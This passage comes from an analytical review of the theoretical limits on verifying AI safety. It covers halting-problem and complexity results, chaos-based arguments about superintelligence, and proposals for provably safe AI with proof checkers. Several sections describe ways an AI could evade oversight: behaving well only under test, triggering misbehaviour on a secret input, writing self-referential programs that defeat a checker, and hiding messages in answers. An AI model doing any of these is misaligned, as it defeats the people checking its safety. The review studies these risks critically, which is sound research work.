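The judge has to recognise harm from a single input and output. Suppose an agent that manages prescriptions orders, in separate steps, two medicines that are safe alone but dangerous together. A judge that examines one step at a time would approve both. The designers could give the judge the whole history, but it would still have to predict how the outputs affect patients. That requires a world model, a formal model of the environment in which the system acts. The proof does not cover errors in that model.

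The filter also requires a harmless standard output for every input. A chatbot can meet this requirement by declining to answer, but an aircraft's flight computer can't safely stop sending commands to the control surfaces.

Finally, the judge itself must always finish. This is a problem when the output is a program, as AI output often is. Correctly determining, for every submitted program, whether it would ever do harm runs into the halting problem again. The judge would therefore have to reject some harmless programs or limit how long programs can run.

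The filter works best when a single output can reveal a violation, such as exceeding a maximum motor speed or a payment limit. For example, Melo and colleagues describe a network that is meant to output the probability that an image shows a cat, with a final step that forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. The step guarantees that the output is a valid probability, but not that it is accurate.

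### Finite computers and time limits

Another reply to the 2021 theorem is that real computers have finite memory and operators can limit how long a program runs, which makes the question decidable. Pérez-Acle considered a setting in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. He proved that a perfect gatekeeper would still be too slow.

Suppose the rule is that a program must not do X within T steps. To prove the theorem, take any checker and write a program that does the following:

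1. Run the checker on this program's own code, with the time limit T.
2. If the verdict is "safe", do X.
3. If the verdict is "unsafe", stop without doing X.

If a checker reaches a verdict on this program with a few steps left before the time limit T, the verdict is wrong, whether it is "safe" or "unsafe". A checker that is always right must therefore spend essentially the whole time limit on this program. The program can be very short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of T. Similarly, a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits of memory or more.

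Pérez-Acle ran this construction against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time limit was always right. The other seven included one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin. Each of the seven was wrong about the program written against it at every time limit.

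When programs can run without a time limit, every sound method of certifying them misses infinitely many safe ones. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does X if it finds one. A sound method can never issue that certificate, because the program would then do X. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. It is slightly longer than the code of the method that fails to certify it.

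But Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need a verdict on every program, only a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux operating system, for example, runs certain add-on programs inside its core only if a verifier can prove them safe. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in every transaction. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the recipient can check. All three give up some safe programs or some running time in return for a guarantee.

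### A test on 2.2 million random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how often ordinary programs are unsafe, meaning that they eventually carry out a forbidden instruction. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and only 1.6% of them were unsafe. He then checked how many of the unsafe programs a short test run would miss.

| Length of test run | Unsafe programs missed |
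|---|---|
| 8 steps | None of the shortest programs, 30.2% of the longest |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of the longest |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of the longest |
| 64 steps | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 steps or more | None |

He also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a restricted version of the same language. Every unsafe program broke the rule by the sixth step. He concludes from these counts that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical".

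The results were less reassuring for a different rule, which requires a program to keep a secret by publishing the same sequence whichever of two secret values it receives. The test wrongly failed a small share of the programs that kept the secret, however long it ran, with up to 0.37% failing at the greatest lengths. These programs published the same endless sequence in both cases but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

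The simulation covers tiny programs made of random instructions, and Pérez-Acle says that it does not estimate how deployed AI agents behave. He also left out programs whose status he could not establish, which are the most likely to contain a late violation. The results are good evidence that undecidability rarely causes problems by chance, but only for programs that nobody designed or trained.

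### Whether a trained AI system resembles an adversary

A trained AI system is not much like a random program or a program built to defeat its checker. A random program that breaks a rule usually does so within a few steps, because nothing in it delays the violation. A trained system can respond to complicated cues, so it might behave well in every test and badly only when it encounters a certain phrase or date. But there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a system that runs its checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict.

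Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that greater capability makes the worst case more typical. A capable system with the wrong goal would search for loopholes instead of finding them by chance, and might behave well during testing but not afterwards. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of tests can affect behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. Such training may make models look safer than they are, but the experiment does not show that any model set out to deceive its testers.

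A system that recognises tests can behave differently during them, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on observed behaviour. This does not depend on the halting problem and would remain true even if the system always finished within a second. A proof about the system's code and parameters would still cover its behaviour outside the tests. For large neural networks, the obstacles to such a proof are their size and the lack of an exact specification.

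An AI system that writes programs and has access to the checker could deliberately write the kind of program Pérez-Acle describes. That program would defeat a fast checker that gives a verdict on everything, but a sound checker whose assumptions hold would refuse to certify it. A developer using the sound checker would lose some useful programs but would not admit a harmful one.

### Three later results and their definitions of safety

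Three later papers reach broader conclusions, each with its own definition of safety. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers whether one system can be safe, trusted and as capable as humans. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers whether a fixed set of axioms can certify every safe action. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers systems that rewrite themselves.

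| | What "safe" means | The task that the paper claims is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahy and Sharan | The system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer | A safe system that people trust solves every problem for which a human has a proof |
| Hasan | One output satisfies a stated policy for one input | A fixed formal theory proves every case of compliance |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The function a program computes belongs to a chosen set | A procedure determines whether any program's safety status will survive its next modification |

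**Truthful systems.** Panigrahy and Sharan define trust as the assumption that a system is safe. In the simplest version of their proof, a system A assesses whether programs stop, and A itself always finishes. A program G runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always stops, G enters an endless loop; otherwise G stops at once. If A never makes a false claim, it cannot answer that G always stops, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

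The proof is valid, but the human's advantage comes from being outside the system that G targets. A second AI system that trusted A could solve the problem just as easily. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are better reasoners in general. Their definition of human-level ability is very strict, because a system that surpassed every expert would not meet it if it could not solve this one puzzle. Their definition of safety concerns truth rather than harm, so a system that answers "don't know" to everything counts as safe.

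Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that state probabilities. Even if each stated probability only has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, a system that always finishes must decline to answer about some program that provably stops with at least 99% probability. They acknowledge that these are worst cases but suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system itself may not be far-fetched once such systems are widely capable.

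The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million zeros. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string x, and assumes that a fixed share of all strings of certain lengths comply with the policy. Under this assumption, many compliant strings are highly complex.

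For large enough n, a fixed sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print x. The program's length would grow only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, and x's complexity could not be above n.

Hasan's theorem concerns proofs that a case is both compliant and complex, but a verifier only has to prove compliance. The theorem therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. For example, if a policy requires a car's speed to be below 50 km/h, a verifier can compare the speed with 50 and ignore the accompanying sensor record, even if the record is long and patternless. Some policies do have compliant cases that no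 fixed theory can certify, but the complexity of those cases is not the reason.

**Self-modifying systems.** Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule that turns each program into its next version. The proof assumes that the rule preserves the safety status of some programs and changes that of others, and that its effect depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. Under these assumptions, no procedure can determine for every program whether its next version will have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this new property of programs.

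The paper also concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after modification. This is true for some definitions of safety and some modifications, but not for all. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification deletes every answer except one. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so the outcome is predictable. The conclusion does hold if a program is safe when it answers 0 to question 0, and the modification makes it answer question 0 as it previously answered question 1. The old version can be safe whatever it answers to question 1, and no general procedure can determine whether that answer is 0.

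Gumbau Mezquita also objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can list every statement that is true in all finite structures. Restricting AI to finite machines therefore does not make it possible to certify safety across all possible machines. But a developer usually needs a proof only for the machine in use. If the system modifies itself, the developer can require a new proof before each change takes effect, although this means rejecting some safe changes that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita, who ties generality to unrestricted self-modification, would not call such a system general. But a system could be general in the ordinary sense of being able to do any intellectual work that people do, even if its self-modification were restricted.

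Another theorem in the paper shows that a system can pass any finite set of tests and still misbehave on other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita extends this limit to every checker that finishes, but a checker that reads code can cover infinitely many cases. For example, Astrée can establish that a variable stays below 1,000 on every pass through a loop by checking one step.

### Results based on computing time

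Other papers argue that checking safety would take too long rather than that it is undecidable. Yao proves that it is coNP-complete to verify that a system never produces a harmful output on any input of a given size. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. A fast method of checking every such system would therefore imply that P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

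Yao also describes verification as requiring exponentially more computation as capability grows, which coNP-completeness does not establish. To support such claims, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by AI, with a computer-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

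*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) considers an AI system that follows written principles containing ambiguous terms. "Helpful", for example, might mean doing what users ask or serving their best interests. Each term has two possible meanings, some combinations are forbidden, and the system must find out whether any consistent interpretation exists. Young proves that this is as hard as 3-SAT. The paper then proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a system that answers a complex question quickly cannot have fully checked its interpretation, because such problems typically take exponential time in the worst case.

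The refutation removes the support for that premise for 3-SAT, the problem Young's proof relies on. Solving 3-SAT could still take an enormous amount of time, even if that time grows more slowly than exponentially. A method that needed 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for instance, would take about 10^30 steps for 1,000 variables. The rule of thumb was weak even before the refutation, because the difficulty of the worst case is a poor guide to the difficulty of checking a particular set of principles. Young's example has three terms and eight combinations, five of which are consistent, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

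Most of the other results do not depend on the hypothesis, including the NP-completeness and coNP-completeness results and Pérez-Acle's time limit theorem, which rests on self-reference. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 proof that verifying even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that some cases of that problem require exponential amounts of memory. Gumbau Mezquita, however, claims that some checks on a fixed machine take exponential time if P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That assumption rules out only polynomial time, so the claim of exponential time would need a further assumption.

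Yao also uses cryptography to argue that a system could contain a harmful behaviour that no efficient method can find. But in Yao's construction, the system misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the problem only about one time in 1,000. A behaviour triggered by a single secret input would be much harder to find.

Examples based on unsolved problems can also go out of date. Pérez-Acle's paper of November 2026 uses programs that search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule leads every positive whole number to 1. The paper treats both conjectures as open. Both programs passed his tests at every length up to a million steps. As a check, he tested a program based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed at step 1,001. A proof of either conjecture would certify the matching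 program, just as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled whether one Turing machine halts, but it would not provide a method for certifying other programs.

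## Chaos in arguments about what advanced AI could foresee

Besides the limits that undecidability places on what people can prove about an AI system, sensitive dependence limits how far ahead the system could predict the world around it. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this second limit. Some argue that chaos would constrain even a superintelligence and make certain catastrophes less likely. Others argue that chaos would prevent anyone, including the AI itself, from controlling the side effects of self-sufficient AI, and that these effects would eventually kill everyone.

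Both arguments start from a real limit on predicting details, but neither conclusion follows from that limit alone. An agent can often achieve its aims without forecasting far ahead, and a mathematician can sometimes prove that a chaotic system will stay within safe bounds forever.

### How far ahead anyone could predict a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a simplified table on which a ball moves without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. A small error in the forecast of the ball's path grows in four steps:

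1. The ball hits a disk at a distance d to one side of where the forecaster expected.
2. Because the disk is curved, its surface at that spot faces a slightly different direction. The difference is an angle of at least d/R.
3. The bounce doubles this angle, so the ball leaves in a direction that differs from the forecast by at least 2d/R.
4. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2Ld/R from the predicted path, which is 5d.

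Each collision therefore multiplies the error by at least five. The table shows how an error the width of an atom (10^−10 metres) grows, and what happens if the forecaster measures a million times more precisely.

| Collisions | Atom-sized initial error | Initial error a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 nanometres | 0.00006 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 mm | 0.04 nanometres |
| 12 | 2.4 cm | 24 nanometres |
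| 16 | Larger than the table | 0.015 mm |
| 20 | Larger than the table | 1 cm |

After 12 collisions, the atom-sized error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. The error reaches the width of the gap after ln(0.05/10^−10)/ln 5, or about 12.4 collisions. A million times more precision adds only ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about 8.6 collisions, because the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of precision.

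Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit, citing the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, which prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the speed of an object exactly. But the principle permits smaller errors in position for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows an initial error of about 10^−17 metres, small enough to predict about 22 collisions. In practice, heat and rough surfaces would make the forecast fail much sooner. Both limits rule out long forecasts, since predicting 100 collisions would require an initial error below 10^−71 metres.

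### AI risk scenarios that chaos might weaken

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to AI. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could build better instruments and find patterns that people have missed, but it could not recover information that its measurements never contained. It could still predict long-run statistics for many chaotic systems, but not when those statistics change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

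Heninger's research group lists the consequences for AI risk in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), which it presents as a basis for discussion and not as firm conclusions. It considers several scenarios less plausible because of chaos:

- An AI confined to a computer makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that the AI has planned, ending in factories that build weapons.
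- An AI simulates a person's brain, tries out many messages on the simulation, and sends the person the one that works best.
- An AI threatens to torture simulated copies of a person, who can't be sure of not being one of the copies.
- Two agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices, which philosophers call acausal trade.

The first scenario requires an impossible forecast, though AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's concerns about AI depend on that scenario. The others require an accurate model of a particular mind. Small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, with errors more than doubling within a second, so a simulated brain might soon act differently from the original. But researchers can't easily distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain, and much human behaviour is predictable anyway.

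A manipulator may not need to simulate a victim's brain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter objects that many people are already good at manipulating others without simulating a brain. Another suggests that chaos in the mind might at least force a manipulator to keep intervening, so that victims could recover by breaking off contact. AI Impacts proposed checking how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, but had not done so.

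Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build, because engineers might be unable to emulate a brain. This matters less now that developers have built highly capable systems without emulating one.

### Acting without a long forecast

Critics reply that the same argument implies people should be unable to achieve much, because chaos is common, plans require prediction, and people cannot predict chaotic systems for long either. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and live in Antarctica. Showing that AI could not do much better than people would require showing that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress suggests otherwise. AI Impacts itself doubts that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many tasks that have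 nothing to do with chaos.

An agent can also avoid situations that it cannot predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at a ramp, which keeps it away from the most chaotic parts of the table. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024), engineers can similarly reject a proposed design if its equations are chaotic, before spending money on a forecast that will never work. A superintelligence could also choose plans that do not depend on such forecasts.

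Frequent correction is another way around the limit. Suppose a camera measures the ball's path to within 0.1 mm after every collision and a magnet nudges the ball back on course. The error grows to about 0.5 mm by the next disk, and the next correction brings it back to 0.1 mm. The ball can keep bouncing among the disks for as long as the machine runs, even though the camera's error is a million times the width of an atom.

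Finally, an agent can change the system. It could add more flippers to the pinball table, just as a town can build a sea wall without knowing the date of the next storm. Fast vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic.

A small push can have a large effect on a chaotic system, but whoever pushes has to keep observing the system and pushing again, or its path will soon diverge from the plan. Other agents who react faster may also undo the effect. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt plans that depend on a single action followed by a long chain of unobserved events. It offers little protection against an AI that can observe and act repeatedly, so developers have a reason to limit how often a confined system can do so.

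### Landry and Ellen's argument that control must fail

The philosopher Forrest Landry uses the same limit to argue that advanced AI would be more dangerous, not less. Remmelt Ellen, the programme coordinator of AI Safety Camp, has summarised Landry's reasoning several times, most fully in *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023). The argument concerns machinery that learns and also produces and maintains all its own parts, from the mines to the chip factories, without human help. Ellen counts such machinery as safe only if someone can guarantee an upper limit on the probability that it eventually kills everyone. The argument has four steps:

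1. To keep its effects safe, the machinery must detect what is happening, model it, simulate the results of possible actions, compare those results with a standard, and correct its course.
2. The machinery can do none of these things completely. Its sensors miss most of its physical side effects, and chaos can amplify some of those into large changes that it can neither predict nor correct.
3. Some uncontrolled effects happen to help the parts that caused them survive or multiply. Those parts become more common, as in natural selection, whatever goals the designers chose.
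4. Machines need different conditions from people. To make chips, for example, a factory has to melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C. As the machinery changes the Earth to suit its own parts, people can no longer live there.

Landry estimates that this process would destroy the Earth's ecosystems in less than 500 years. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*, 2023), he argues that every part of the control process faces insurmountable barriers and that failure in any one part would make AI unsafe. He also cites Rice's theorem as a reason no algorithm can determine whether an AI system is aligned.

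The first two steps support the claim that control is never complete. But Ellen accepts that the real question is whether more control is possible than necessary. The essay contains no estimate of either amount, and it omits the formal reasoning an impossibility proof would need. Even if nobody could guarantee safety, the conclusion that extinction is certain would still depend on steps 3 and 4, which concern selection, not chaos.

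### Replies to Landry and Ellen

A commenter on *The Control Problem* argues that machines could have values that resist these pressures, much as most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for many generations. Ellen replies that people and cows, unlike people and machines, need similar conditions to live, and that nearly every part of the machinery would have to show such restraint. The commenter also suggests that machines could move into space, but Ellen expects some would stay because the Earth already has the resources and infrastructure they need.

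The same commenter proposes many redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once to cause a disaster. Ellen accepts that redundancy works for aircraft software in stable conditions, but objects that learning machinery keeps changing in ways the original safeguards were not designed for. The objection is serious because one such change could defeat all the safeguards together, as a single flood did at Fukushima, but it does not show that this would necessarily happen.

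Other critics expect a capable AI to correct its own errors, which is plausible for accidental copying errors. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file to detect changes, would miss a random error only about once in 10^77 cases. Such checks would almost eliminate natural selection among faulty copies of a program, but they would not prevent selection among changes that the machinery makes deliberately as it learns, or among variations in its hardware.

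Critics also point out that a robust design does not require full prediction. The proof about the thermostat and the chemical tank, for example, needed only a range of heating rates. Ellen doubts that any such range could hold for machinery that rebuilds itself, and places the burden of proof on those who want to build it. He complains in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (Ellen, 2025) that people who call the problem solvable in principle rarely explain what they mean. Demanding a safety argument from developers is reasonable, but the lack of one does not prove that extinction is inevitable.

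### A chaotic system that stays within bounds

Lorenz's 1963 weather model shows that unpredictable details need not lead to unpredictable harm. In this model, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 within 15 units of time. But a short proof limits the values of x, y and z forever:

1. Let D = x² + y² + (z − 38)². This is the squared distance between the current state and the point where x = 0, y = 0 and z = 38.
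2. Calculate how fast D changes, using Lorenz's three equations. The result is

   dD/dt = 3,080.5 − 2D − 18x² − (10/3)(z − 7.6)².

3. The last two terms can only reduce D or leave it unchanged, so D falls whenever it is above about 1,540.3.
4. If D starts below that value, it can never rise above it. Since x² is at most D, x always stays between −39.3 and 39.3.

If the fluid's overturning speed x is hazardous only above 45, the system is safe forever, although nobody can predict x on a distant date. The proof also allows for some structural model error. If unknown disturbances changed each of the three rates by up to 1 unit at every moment, the limit on x would rise only from 39.3 to about 40.2. The same disturbances would soon make a forecast of the exact path wrong.

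The result depends on where the hazard begins. If speeds above 10 were harmful, the system would typically become hazardous repeatedly. Nobody could predict the dates far in advance, but an analyst could estimate how often the speed would exceed 10. Harm can also be practically certain even when its details are unpredictable. Without correction, almost every pinball eventually escapes from Heninger's three disks, though nobody may be able to predict when or in which direction.

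Similarly, an AI could pursue a plan that leads to the same harmful outcome along many different paths. The plan would still cause harm even if chaos kept the AI from predicting which path events would take.

Landry and Ellen also predict one outcome from many unpredictable paths, so they need to show that selection would overcome every possible limit on the machinery. The temperature example does not show this, because a factory can melt silicon in a furnace without heating the surrounding town. However, the proof for Lorenz's model works because the equations never change, whereas the machinery Landry and Ellen describe would keep altering its own programs and parts. A guarantee would have to hold through every alteration, and nobody has shown how to give one for machinery that runs itself for centuries.

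## Proposals for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees

Nobody can yet guarantee that self-rebuilding machinery will stay safe for centuries, but some researchers want safety guarantees for the AI systems that developers may deploy soon. They propose requiring a powerful system to prove that an action is safe before taking it. A small, trusted program would check the proof and block any action without a valid one.

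This design avoids the halting problem because a given proof is easy to check, even when no procedure can decide the question for every program. But the proof is about a formal model, so the guarantee can fail if the model or the specification is wrong. Since 2025, AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, but it has helped much less in building models of human bodies or behaviour accurate enough to support a proof of safety.

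### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base *Provably Safe Systems* on the fact that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is provably impossible. They want developers to deploy only proof-carrying code, and chip makers to build hardware that runs nothing else. Similar chips would control drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories, checking a formal rule before each device acted. They expect that most deployed programs would not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs.

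Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs with three parts:

- The world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a proof that an output meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

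The paper ranks possible versions of each part. Verifiers range from level 0, where they give no guarantee, to level 10, where they produce a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing and automated searches for failures fall in between, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

An AI system that manages an electricity grid could work as follows:

1. The system proposes a plan for switching power lines over the next ten minutes.
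2. It supplies a proof that no line in the world model exceeds its limit for any demand within a stated range.
3. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead.
4. If the proof is missing or wrong, a simpler backup controller runs the grid.
5. Sensors compare the real grid with the world model, and the backup also takes over if the two diverge.

### How requiring a proof avoids undecidability

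The theorem that harm is undecidable concerns a procedure that must give the right verdict on every program. The verifier has the easier task of checking whether each line of a given proof follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that has about 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. The AI system does this search, and nobody has to trust it, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

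Like other sound checkers, the verifier would block some safe programs. For example, it would block the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture until someone proved the conjecture. Omohundro answers critics who raise the halting problem by arguing that developers can write programs that are easy to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on the fact that real computers have finitely many states, and on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. The claim is true in principle for a fully described finite computer, since an exhaustive check of its states that found no violation would itself be a proof. But that proof could be far too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for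 one is a good reason to withhold permission, but weak evidence that an attack exists.

### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that the proposals promise guarantees about the physical world, when proofs can only concern models of it. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the design of its onboard computer system for errors, but had not proved that the rover would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

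Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are harder to model than a landing. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, developers would need to know who will read it, where it will be reposted and what its readers already believe. Even perfect physical laws would not be enough without accurate data on the initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they suggest inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing for uncertainty.

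He also doubts that AI will fix the models in time. Experts have spent decades on physics and biology without producing models of this kind, so he expects that only an AI far more capable than human experts could produce them, and the danger would already have arrived by the time such an AI existed. Finally, someone who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system. She accepts that users would also need hardware that nobody has tampered with.

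### Where a guarantee for a DNA synthesis machine stops

Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. Dickson's objections apply at each stage of such a proof:

1. The specification has to define harm. A sequence might be the genome of a virus, or someone might insert it into human cells, and the definition has to cover these and every other route.
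2. The world model has to predict what the sequence does in a body. Dickson argues that a precise prediction would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
3. The simulation needs a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A complete brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 trillion.
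4. Someone has to confirm that the machine's circuits match the description in the proof.

The proof therefore fails at its first two steps, before the steps that concern the machine. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark proposed having a biosafety board, not an automatic test, approve a list of safe sequences, with secure hardware preventing the machine from making anything else. This plan is much more practical but narrower than the one in their paper, which also described AI design tools that would release only designs provably safe for humans.

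Ammann proposes something between the two. She argues that modeling each protein a virus could produce next to each protein on the surface of human cells, and showing that no pair would let the virus in, is enough to guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, without simulating a body. This is an over-approximation, so it would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

| Specification for the machine | What a proof could establish | What the proof would take for granted |
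|---|---|---|
| It makes only sequences on an approved list | The program compares every order with the list | The listed sequences are harmless, even if someone joins them together, and nobody has altered the machine |
| It makes no virus that can enter human cells | No pair of proteins in the model allows entry | The model includes every relevant protein and misses no dangerous interaction |
| It makes nothing that could harm people | Very little, for lack of a usable model | A complete account of how a sequence could lead to harm |

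Ammann's method covers one route to harm and would miss a sequence that codes for a toxin. She presents it as a sketch that is beyond current capabilities. Some of the facts needed to predict harm may not exist yet. In an example from *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, and the work is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. Young (2025) goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as harm must be incomplete. Young recommends physical limits that work whatever the software does. The approved list and its secure chip would provide something close to this.

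### Models that are imprecise but never wrong

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is always true. Making that prediction may not require a full description of the starting state. The proofs about the thermostat and Lorenz's weather model worked this way.

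Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by having the world model allow a set of possible actions instead of predicting one. Suppose a driverless car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who moves at up to 3 metres per second covers at most 6 metres in that time. If the car keeps up this speed only while nobody is within 6 metres of the stretch of road it needs for stopping, it will not hit a pedestrian while moving, whatever the pedestrians do. The car would have to drive very slowly in a crowded street to meet the same standard.

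This works because physics limits what a pedestrian can do in two seconds. No similar limit applies to what a person might do after reading a sentence. A model that allowed every possible reaction would always include a harmful one, so the verifier would block every sentence. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, for problems that depend on the actions of particular people, and for systems dominated by chaos. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and similar areas that scientists understand well. She therefore answers Dickson by giving up much of what he said was impossible.

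### Putting a number on errors in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that a guarantee can take the form of a probability. Suppose a proof covers n steps of operation, and at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The system then meets its specification in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

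| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Guarantees are therefore much stronger over short periods, and the system can search for a new proof before each period ends. In one arrangement Ammann describes, the verifier needs to look only about two steps ahead. It checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety, and hands control to that backup before this stops being true.

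The formula does not specify how to obtain ε. Engineers could estimate it from ordinary operation, but an AI system searching for a plan that passes the verifier may find the very cases where the model is wrong. Design rules for bridges have a similar weakness. They work well for people who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still design one that falls.

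Ammann suggests a partial safeguard against hostile AI systems: requiring the system to also prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only give that answer or withhold it, so it could not hide a message in the answer or select a dangerous variant. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so she would also accept a limit on how many answers the system can choose from.

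Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

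Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, calls the approach "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's reply. He adds that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its safety were truly guaranteed. This objection mainly shows that the word "guaranteed" is misleading. The proof holds only while the model's assumptions do, and monitoring is a way to find out when they no longer hold.

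### What tools can verify about neural networks

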